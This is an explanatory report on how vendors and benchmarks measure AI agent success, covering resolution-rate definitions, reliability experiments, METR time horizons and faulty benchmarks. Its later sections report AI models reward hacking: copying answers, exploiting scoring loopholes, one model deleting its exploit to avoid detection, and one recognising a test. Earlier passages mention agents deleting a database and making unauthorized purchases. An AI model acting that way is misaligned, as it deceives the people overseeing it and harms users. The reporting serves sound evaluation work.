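Averages and comparisons can also depend on which customers the vendor includes. Fin's *Improve customer engagement with the #1 AI Agent* advertises an average resolution rate of 76%, and quotes a customer, Aspire, whose rate rose from about 15% with an earlier bot to 40% with Fin. A buyer in Aspire's position would get little more than half the advertised average. Fin also advertises that it "wins every head-to-head test" on resolution rate, and says its customers ran the tests. Those customers probably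 don't include companies that compared several agents and bought a rival's.

A model's developer can also choose among versions. In April 2025, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for its model Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta disclosed that the score belonged to an experimental version adapted for conversation. It released a different version for download, which ranked far lower when LMArena later tested it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. These were tests of chat models, but a vendor of agents can select versions in the same way.

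Reporting only the best score from many versions of an agent inflates the result, even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose a vendor tests ten versions, each with a true success rate of 80%, on separate random samples of 100 tasks. Each score will typically miss the true rate by about four points, and the highest of the ten will average about 86%. The vendor can count every success and failure correctly and publish that score, but customers will still get an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. Testing the chosen version again on new tasks would remove this bias.

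### How vendors count resolutions

A resolution rate depends on which conversations count as resolved and which go into the total. Intercom explains both choices in unusual detail. The resolved count for its AI agent, Fin, includes conversations where the customer leaves silently after an answer, and its billing help page, *Fin AI Agent outcomes* by Sher, gives further rules.

Some of these limit the count. Fin has to give an actual answer, so replying to "hello" doesn't qualify. If Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never responds, the conversation counts as abandoned.

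Other rules expand what counts as a resolution. A conversation that Fin has answered still counts as resolved if an employee takes over or closes it, as long as the customer hasn't asked for further help. A company can also set Fin to collect information before passing a customer to a person. If a customer asks for a person and then gives up without supplying the information, Intercom counts a resolution and charges for it. The same page promises that Intercom will never charge when a customer explicitly asks for a human, so a buyer should get Intercom to state in writing which rule applies.

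Over four weeks, Fin took part in 40 conversations for one customer, bosbeest, and marked 16 of them (40%) as resolved. The customer read those 16 and judged that Fin hadn't solved 9 of them, which leaves 7 out of 40, or 17.5%. (The customer's post gives 12.5%, apparently an arithmetic slip.) The sample is tiny and comes from an unhappy customer, so it can't show how common such errors are, but any company using Fin could repeat the check in an afternoon.

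In July 2026 Intercom also stopped counting conversations that Fin had no opportunity to answer when it calculates the resolution rate, as Sher explains in *Update to Fin performance metrics*. These include conversations where the company has set Fin to pass a topic straight to staff, the customer asks for a person before asking a question, or Fin has reached a usage limit. In Sher's example, a company has 1,000 conversations, of which Fin was active in 750, could answer 500 and resolved 250. The old method divides the 250 by 750 and gives a rate of 33%, while the new one divides it by 500 and gives 50%. Fin still resolves 25% of all conversations, a figure Intercom calls the automation rate.

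Intercom argues that the old rate penalized Fin for conversations it never had a chance to resolve, which is a fair point when judging the quality of its answers. The automation rate is more useful to a company deciding how many support staff it needs. Fin's advertised 76% uses the narrower total, according to a note on its product page. Intercom has recalculated its customers' rates only as far back as October 2025, so older figures may not be comparable.

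Together, the two decisions can change a rate a lot. Suppose a company receives 1,000 support conversations, and 250 go to staff before the agent has answered anything. Of the 750 customers who get an answer from the agent, 200 say it helped, 300 leave without replying and 250 ask for more help. The company then phones the 300 who left and learns that 180 had what they needed. If the 200 who said it helped were right, the agent helped 380 people.

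| What counts as resolved | Share of all 1,000 conversations | Share of the 750 answered |
|---|---|---|
| The customer said it helped (200) | 20% | 27% |
| The customer got what they needed (380) | 38% | 51% |
| The customer said it helped or left silently (500) | 50% | 67% |

The agent's work is identical in every cell. Counting silent customers and leaving out unanswered conversations, as Intercom now does, gives the highest figure.

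The narrower total also lets the rate rise without any extra resolutions. Suppose the company tells its agent to send billing disputes straight to staff, which removes 100 of the 250 conversations in which customers had asked for more help. The agent now answers 650 conversations and the vendor still counts 500 as resolved, so the rate rises from 67% to 77%. Those 100 customers may be better off because they reach a person sooner, but the share of all 1,000 conversations counted as resolved is still 50%.

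Some vendors try to find out what happened to customers who stopped replying. Zendesk waits 72 hours after the last message, then has a language model judge from the conversation whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Since May 2026, it has called conversations that pass "verified resolutions" and those that don't "contained resolutions", and has charged only for verified resolutions. This is stricter than counting all silence as success, but the model is given only the text, so a conversation can pass even if a promised refund never arrived. Zendesk also runs the model and earns money when a conversation passes, so buyers have reason to check a sample of the results.

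Another approach is to count how many customers come back. Intercom's rule cancels a resolution only if the customer returns to the same conversation, so someone who starts a new one about the same problem doesn't affect the rate. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, Osmundsen (2026), who works for a company that uses Intercom, asked Intercom to report these customers too, arguing that a high resolution rate with few returning customers is much stronger evidence than a high resolution rate alone. Intercom marked the request as released in June 2026. The measure will miss people who gave up and include some who returned about something else, but it is based on what customers did, not on a guess about what their silence meant.

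### How much vendors disclose

A buyer could allow for many of these choices if vendors described them, but few do. Jovanović found that only three of the ten vendors that published a resolution rate said what they counted as a resolution.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the most systematic survey of disclosure about general-purpose agents. The researchers selected 30 agents from 95 candidates. Each had to be able to carry out most of a task on its own, use tools to change things and handle varied work. It also had to attract substantial public interest or come from a large or prominent developer. The 30 include ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in public sources up to the end of 2025, and a second researcher reviewed every entry. They didn't test the agents.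 They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four companies sent substantive comments.

The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. They found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents and could document it for only three. Only nine agents had scores on capability benchmarks. Four had a safety report about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. According to the AI Agent Index website, of the 13 agents with the most advanced autonomy, only those four had published safety tests of the agent.

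Vendors disclosed least about agents sold to businesses. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight pieces of information about safety and testing for each agent, and found nothing for 66% of the entries for business agents, compared with 44% for chat products. Vendors of business agents mostly treated safety as data security and compliance with standards. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its agent product but published neither the method nor the results. Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight points, while the products from Manus and Moonshot AI had information on one each.

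These figures cover only what companies publish. A developer may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private or shown them only to large customers. Many of the safety tests that the Index looked for concern misuse and dangerous capabilities, so the 25 out of 30 isn't a count of vendors that hide their reliability data. The Index also left out agents built for a single field, such as legal work, so its findings may not apply to them. Even so, a buyer relying on public documents at the end of 2025 would have found no benchmark score of any kind for 21 of these 30 prominent agents.

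Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that governments may need to require disclosure. The market for customer-service agents offers some support for this, because a vendor has little to gain by defining its metrics unless buyers insist. Critics can criticize Intercom's resolution rate in detail because Intercom published the rules behind it, but they can't examine the figure of a competitor that advertises 84% without a definition.

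### The case for vendors' own tests

Vendors also know things about their agents that outsiders can't easily find out. Intercom reports more than two million resolutions a week for Fin, so it can study rare problems that a test of a few hundred tasks would probably miss. A vendor can read the full record of a failed run, see which version of the product was running and try a fix. Anthropic warns in its guide that automated tests can create false confidence when they don't match how people use a product, and vendors are in the best position to see that mismatch.

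Some vendors are candid about the weaknesses of their methods. Anthropic disclosed the CORE-Bench errors and Claude's unfair advantage from earlier attempts in its guide. It also recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, and says it doesn't accept a test score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. A buyer can adopt these standards, but they are advice about testing, and the guide contains no pass^k score for any Anthropic product.

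OpenAI has published more detailed results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 18 November, examines how the company's researchers use coding agents and where the agents still perform unevenly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates, which cover tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Tasks | Period | Completed unaided |
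|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| | October 2026 | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models and serves them to users | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 25% |

This is far more useful than a single average because a company can check the kind of work it needs done. OpenAI's agents are fairly good at watching over long-running processes but usually fail at writing infrastructure code. The 25% figure is also easier to believe than most vendors' figures, because OpenAI sells coding agents and gains nothing by understating their success.

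Counting only unaided successes can greatly lower a reported success rate. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes an earlier OpenAI report, from September, which found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. If OpenAI had counted assisted successes too, its success rate for those tasks would have been more than twice as high.

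The estimates have limits that OpenAI partly acknowledges. It cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March may not be due only to better agents. If researchers learn which jobs agents are good at and hand over only those, the success rate will go up even if the agents stay the same. Researchers also rarely need the same job done eight times, so records of everyday work are of little use for measuring consistency.

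At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day in October, and agents run by a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. A customer with a smaller budget might see lower success rates.

Much of this detail disappeared as the results spread. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, kept the contrast between the best and worst kinds of work, but the article's page title gave 46% as the share of "multi-hour research tasks" that agents finish. OpenAI reported 46% only for tasks of two to four hours, and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

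## Independent experiments that run agents repeatedly

Researchers outside the companies that sell agents have less reason to pick easy tasks or publish only favorable scores. They can also test what a single success rate doesn't measure, such as whether an agent that handles a request today will handle the same request tomorrow. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran such an experiment, measuring consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately. OpenAI and Google contributed computing credits, though the findings aren't flattering to either company.

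### How the Princeton experiment worked

The team used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first was a set of 165 questions from GAIA, which require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. Each question has one short correct answer. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, where a run succeeds only if the agent leaves the booking database in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team kept the remaining 26.

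The plan was to run every task five times under identical conditions, and then to repeat the tasks under changed ones:

- Rewording: another model, GPT-4o, rewrote each request in five ways to imitate hurried users, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments.
- Faults: the test software interrupted one in five tool calls with a timeout, a server error or a similar failure.
- Changed interfaces: the team altered field names, date formats and the layout of data without altering their meaning.

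After each run, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. The team also used GPT-4o to check the records of the runs for broken rules. It publishes the results in its paper and on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* as scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

### Getting the same result twice

The main measure of consistency is called outcome consistency:

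outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task contributes 1 if all five have the same result, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

According to Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA*, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 62.8% of its GAIA runs and had an outcome consistency of 0.60. An outcome consistency that low means at least two fifths of the questions had mixed results. Together, the two figures imply that GPT-5.5 had only about an even chance of answering the same question correctly twice.

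The outcome consistency formula gives full marks to an agent that fails every time, which is a serious drawback for buyers. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the experiment, answered 12.9% of GAIA questions correctly and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest, answered 79.2%, yet both have an outcome consistency of 0.84. Claude 3 Haiku mostly fails the same questions each time, while Gemini 3.5 Flash mostly gets the same questions right. Outcome consistency therefore means little without the success rate. Pass^k avoids this problem because an agent that always fails scores zero.

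An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, even if four out of five runs agreed. *New Paper*, which announced the team's preprint, reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, but this was in effect the share of tasks on which all runs had the same result. Four readers independently spotted the error. The corrected scores, averaged over both benchmarks, range from 0.55 to 0.87, although newer models and repairs to the GAIA harness account for some of the change.

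Two runs can also reach the same result in different ways. The team compared the mix of actions in each run and their order, and found that agents were more consistent in the mix (scores of 0.77 to 0.90) than in the order (0.58 to 0.78). Such variation might matter to an accountant who has to check how an agent approved a payment, but probably not to a customer who wants the right refund.

Resource use also varied between runs. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for steady use of resources such as money, time and calls to the model. Under the team's formula, this means the typical variation between runs of the same task was about half the average amount used. A company that budgets from the average could get some bills that are higher than it expected.

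### Rewording, faults and changed interfaces

The team measured robustness as an agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. Most agents scored close to 1 for faults and changed interfaces. Rewording lowered scores more, especially on GAIA, where they ranged from 0.66 to 1. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88 there because its success rate fell from about 79% to about 70% when the same questions were reworded in a more casual style.

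Most recent models did only slightly worse on the reworded airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On GAIA, a misread question can lead the agent to run a different web search, and each later step can take it further from the answer. If they are right, a customer-service agent that handles typos well may still be fragile when sold for open-ended research.

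The test itself may have caused some of the lost accuracy. GPT-4o had to preserve every detail when it rewrote a question, but the only check the published procedure describes is discarding very short versions. If a rewording dropped an instruction about the answer's format, a competent agent could fail GAIA's exact-match scoring.

The high scores in the fault tests are weaker evidence than they appear. In the team's pseudocode, the test software retries an interrupted call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the successive retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of succeeding. Only 10.5% of interruptions (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 2% of all calls, would reach the agent as failures. An agent that made ten calls would see no failures in about four runs out of five. The experiment shows that agents cope with occasional glitches, but a buyer would still need to find out what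 happens when the payment system is down for an hour. The team also acknowledges that it tested only some of the changes that agents meet in use.

### Knowing when it has failed

Many vendors promise that their agents pass difficult cases to people, but this works only if the agent can tell which cases are difficult. Rabanser and colleagues tested two abilities that are easy to confuse.

Calibration measures whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate. If it reports 80% confidence on each of 100 tasks, it should complete about 80 of them. Discrimination is the chance that the agent reported higher confidence on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and a company can't use its confidence to decide which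 cases to check.

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Even on the airline tasks, the confidence ratings were of little practical use, because for most models, setting aside the lowest-confidence cases raised the success rate no more than setting aside random ones. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

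The overall predictability score combines the two abilities in a measure called the Brier score, which the team reverses so that higher is better:

predictability = 1 − the average of (confidence − result)²

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so an agent that claims complete confidence every time gets a predictability score equal to its success rate. Averaged over both benchmarks, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a success rate of 80.0%, a predictability score of 0.81 and a discrimination score of only 0.54. It would have scored 0.80 on predictability by claiming complete confidence on every task. A buyer who saw only the 0.81 could easily conclude that the agent's confidence was a good guide to when it needed help.

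The team used agents' own ratings because ordinary customers can get them. A vendor may have something better, such as a separate model trained to predict failures. It can show this by reporting both the success rate on the cases its agent handled itself and the share of cases the agent passed to people.

### Broken rules and wrong refunds

To measure safety on the airline tasks, GPT-4o checked whether each agent had made unauthorized changes, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped identity checks, or let a customer talk it out of company policy. The team then combined how often agents broke these rules with how much harm the violations could do:

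safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Recent models broke rules far less often. Claude 3 Haiku broke them in about 64% of runs, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, did so in about 5%, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2*. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation across all the models, which may be the study's most useful result for a company that wants an agent to handle refunds unattended.

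Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score. Otherwise, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% could offset the disasters with high scores on other measures.

The safety scores depend heavily on GPT-4o, an older model than most of those it judged, and the team leaves validation by human reviewers to future work. The team also converts GPT-4o's ratings to severity scores leniently. The judge's instructions describe a rating of 6 to 8 out of 10 as "high" severity and give exposure of personal data as an example, but the team counts these ratings as medium, with half the weight of the worst violations. This choice partly explains its finding that most violations were of low to moderate severity.

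### How much reliability has improved

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The team's main conclusion is that it has improved only slightly over 24 months, while success rates have risen steeply. Gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The oldest and newest models in the experiment show where the overall score changed:

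| Average over both benchmarks | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The difference between the first and last rows is less informative than it looks. Claude 3 Haiku fails five times out of six and still scores 0.69, so newer models had little room to improve on it. Its consistency score is high partly because it fails so regularly. A model that goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding becomes much more useful, but its consistency score may hardly change. Most of the rise in overall reliability comes from predictability, which can rise with the success rate even if an agent gets no better at spotting its own failures.

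The evidence about current agents is stronger than the evidence about the trend. Gemini 3.5 Flash had one of the best outcome consistency scores on GAIA, but it answered roughly a fifth of the questions correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others.

The sample of airline tasks is also small, at 26. The paper describes five runs of each task, but Princeton's published success rates for these tasks fit three runs per task. For example, GPT-5.2's 60.3% matches 47 successes in 78 runs. No whole number of successes in 130 runs gives a rate that rounds to 60.3%. GPT-5.2's outcome consistency of 0.795 matches a mix of successes and failures on 6 of the 26 tasks. With so few tasks, differences of several points between agents could easily be luck.

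Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark, and they acknowledge that a different harness could produce quite different results. They also set the models' randomness setting to zero where they could. Products often use a higher setting, so their agents may be less consistent than the ones in the experiment.

None of these scores is a failure rate. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate that probability for general-purpose agents, because there is no agreed definition of failure and no fixed set of demands or operating conditions. A vendor that advertised "0.85 reliability" from a test like theirs would not be claiming that its agent works 85% of the time.

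The team also matched its measures to three well-known failures, including the deletion of a company's database by Replit's coding assistant and an unauthorized purchase by OpenAI's Operator. It concluded that testing could have revealed the weakness behind each failure before release. That is plausible, but the team reached this conclusion after the failures were known and did not test those products.

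### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

One could object that measuring reliability separately is unnecessary, because a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can accurately report complete confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this only for a perfect agent, and they expect researchers to keep devising tasks hard enough that agents sometimes fail. As long as agents do fail, they argue, agents with the same success rate can differ in whether their failures are predictable.

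By their formula, an agent that succeeds on 80% of runs can have an outcome consistency anywhere between 0.36 and 1, so a buyer can't infer much about consistency from the success rate. At 99%, the lowest possible score is 0.96. A buyer whose agent really completes 99% of a narrow set of tasks would therefore learn little from measuring consistency separately.

The objection is weaker for the other dimensions. An agent that completes 99% of neatly worded test requests can still do much worse with real customers' wording. The failures in the remaining 1% might be minor, such as misplaced files, or serious, such as deleted ones. Greater capability may well reduce both problems, but the success rate on the original test can't show whether it has reduced either.

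Not every reliability measure suits every job. The team points out that people who use an agent for brainstorming may want different answers each time, and suggests leaving consistency out of the assessment in such cases.

### Repeated runs on other tasks

An early benchmark that ran agents repeatedly, τ-bench (Yao and colleagues, 2024), found a large gap between occasional and repeated success. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single run, but its pass^8, the rate at which it completed the same task eight times in a row, was below 25%.

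The 2026 results from Li and colleagues and from *Bank-World* show that the gap persists in newer models and other kinds of work. Li and colleagues found a 19-point gap between Claude Opus 5's pass@1 and pass^20, which is smaller than GPT-4o's gap over only eight runs. This may mean that newer agents' failures are less random and more concentrated on the same tasks. But the experiments with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-4o used different tasks, so they can't establish how much the models have improved.

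An agent's results may also vary with the company that hosts its model. OpenRouter, which directs developers' requests to companies that host models, repeatedly tests those services on airline tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. It keeps the tasks, the simulated customer and the scoring the same, and publishes the standard deviation of the results. On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 led its ranking with a success rate of 80.0%. A buyer whose vendor switches to a cheaper host should test the agent again, as after any other update.

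### METR's time horizons

The best-known independent measure of agents is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It is the time that people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, far higher than the first figures.

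The 27 hours in the headline is how long a skilled person would need for the task, and the agent may take much more or much less time. The figure is easy to misread as a claim that an agent can work dependably for 27 hours. The agent fails half of the tasks of that length, a failure rate that a company would not normally accept from a contractor hired for several days' work.

METR calculates a horizon by timing skilled people on a range of tasks, running a model on the same tasks and fitting a curve to the results:

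chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Setting the chance to 80% instead gives a shorter horizon:

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, β is smaller and the gap is wider. Kwa and colleagues estimated horizons of about an hour at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in their 2025 paper. For Claude Opus 4.5, the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. METR estimated the model's 80% horizon at about 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long.

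This ratio varies so much that the 27-hour figure can't be reliably converted into an 80% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio would give nearly seven hours, and Claude Opus 4.5's would give about two and a half. These figures only illustrate the uncertainty and are not measurements of the newer models. A vendor that quotes a 50% horizon should also quote the 80% horizon for the same model and tasks, and even an 80% success rate may be too low for work that nobody checks.

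A time horizon doesn't measure consistency either, because an average success rate of 50% doesn't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time. A buyer would need repeated runs of the same tasks to find out.

METR's update also tested models on work that requires judgement, where they did worse. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is therefore poor evidence that an agent can run a research project or decide a contested insurance claim.

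Results from everyday work are much lower. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them in October 2026, which suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most for that work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that METR-style estimates of the horizon at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style estimates from a separate index of benchmark scores, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. The companies' figures also depend on which tasks their researchers chose to give the agents. Even if Naam's multiples are several times too high, a buyer who planned staffing around the benchmark horizon would expect far too much of the agent.

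## Errors and loopholes in the benchmarks behind the claims

A vendor can run a public benchmark honestly, report the score correctly and still mislead buyers, because the benchmark may be faulty. Its answer key may contain mistakes, its scoring may accept work that a customer would reject, or its answers may have been in the model's training data. Some of these faults raise scores and others lower them, so a buyer can't correct for them by taking a few points off every advertised score.

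Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for trusting a score. The first, task validity, requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second, outcome validity, requires that the scoring passes every run that succeeded and no others. They turned these conditions into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

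### Answer keys that punish correct work

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) audited τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark from which the Princeton team took its airline tasks. In one retail task, the policy allows customers to exchange an item only for a different version of the product, but the answer key requires an exchange for the same version. In one airline task, the policy allows compensation for a delay only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wants neither, but the answer key requires a $150 payment. An agent that follows the policy fails both tasks.

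Rabanser and colleagues compared results with and without the 24 faulty airline tasks. On all 50 tasks, 13 agents scored between 21.3% and 58.8%, according to Princeton's tracker. On the 26 tasks without known errors, Princeton reports scores from 32.1% to 83.1%. Bad answer keys may not explain the whole difference, because the faulty tasks may also have been harder than the rest.

Removing the faulty tasks also improved almost every agent's scores for predictability and safety. Faulty tasks can lower predictability scores because an agent that completes a task correctly and reports high confidence looks overconfident if it is marked wrong. Scores for consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve.

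Agents must have passed some of the faulty tasks too. An agent that scored 83.1% on the 26 clean tasks and failed all the others would score only 43% overall, below the highest score of 58.8%. When the answer key violates the airline's policy, an agent can pass only by violating the policy too, which a buyer doesn't want.

Software benchmarks have similar problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

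- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on particular details, such as a function name that the problem description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If no agent could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. A buyer can learn very little from small differences between leading agents at that level. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark on 484 of the 500 problems, labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

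OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged and judged 249 to be broken. A separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes another audit, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. That range is lower partly because OpenAI also counted tasks that are too easy to pass.

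The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had nevertheless risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these tasks test so little that incomplete work passes. On others, the model may have guessed what the tests required or remembered it from training.

### Scoring that accepts bad work

METR's small 2025 review, which found no usable work among 15 submissions, covered unusually large software changes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a bigger study using SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Nearly all of the changes had passed the automated tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

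About half of the changes that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge into the software. Some had untidy code, some broke other features, and some didn't fix the original problem. To account for strict reviewers in this estimate, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the automated scores on average.

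The agents had one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise, so METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. But a vendor that advertises a SWE-bench score as the share of software problems its agent can fix unaided is probably overstating that share.

The maintainers also looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected good work on only one. Differences in method could explain why this seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and it counted tests that could reject good work, whether or not they had. With only 27 problems, METR's result is also compatible with a true rate as high as 18%.

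Zhu and colleagues measured how much particular faults distorted scores on other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as handling an impossible request | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests try too few kinds of input | Scores about 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (computer security) | Scoring counts some attempted attacks as successful | Scores about 33 points too high |
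| OSWorld, web-browser tasks | Websites changed after the designers wrote the tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

The τ-bench fault affects tasks in which the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a ticket that the policy says can't be changed. The right response leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. An agent that never replied would have scored higher than one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. A buyer can ask any vendor what a do-nothing agent would score on the same test.

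### Loopholes that agents can exploit

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an automated auditor built to look for ways to do this. BenchJack had to run each benchmark through the official procedure and could use only information and actions available to a model taking the test. The UC Berkeley team tried it on ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, OSWorld and WebArena, a test of web browsing.

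BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without completing a single task. The most damaging flaws were basic. Some benchmarks ran the agent and the scoring software in the same environment, so the agent could interfere with the scoring. Others relied on results that the agent could alter, or left the answers where it could access them.

The audit doesn't show that any vendor's score is false. BenchJack was looking for loopholes and could study how the benchmark worked, whereas an agent under test is told to do the task. However, models have also exploited loopholes in ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developer claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the human fixes in the software's change history. It might have solved some of those problems anyway, so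 its score without copying could have been from about 61% to 81%.

Anthropic reported that a model used an exploit and then deleted it to avoid detection. Buyers have reason to worry about this behaviour as well as the inflated score, because an agent that interferes with a benchmark's checks might also interfere with a company's own.

### Answers seen before the test

A benchmark is contaminated if its tasks or answers were in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its problems and their solutions come from public software projects. OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5 could see the correct fix, so a separate model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models being questioned reproduced fixes or descriptions for some problems.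 Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID.

This proves exposure, but not how many points it added to any score. Another OpenAI finding comes closer to showing an effect on scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description never clearly asked for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which release had introduced it. A model that has memorized the answer can therefore pass a faulty test that an equally capable model without that memorization would fail. It would not have this advantage on a customer's private software.

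Rabanser and colleagues note that agents with web access can also look up published answers during a test. Many questions in GAIA, the other benchmark in their experiment, require web access, so testers can't simply disconnect the agent.

An agent may also detect that it is being tested. On the same problem, GPT-5.2's reasoning included the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior." An agent that detects a test can aim for whatever the tests are likely to check, even if the user asked for something slightly different. The example doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would have worked differently for a customer, but a buyer can't assume that an agent will be as careful when nothing in the task suggests a test.

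### Who decides whether a run succeeded

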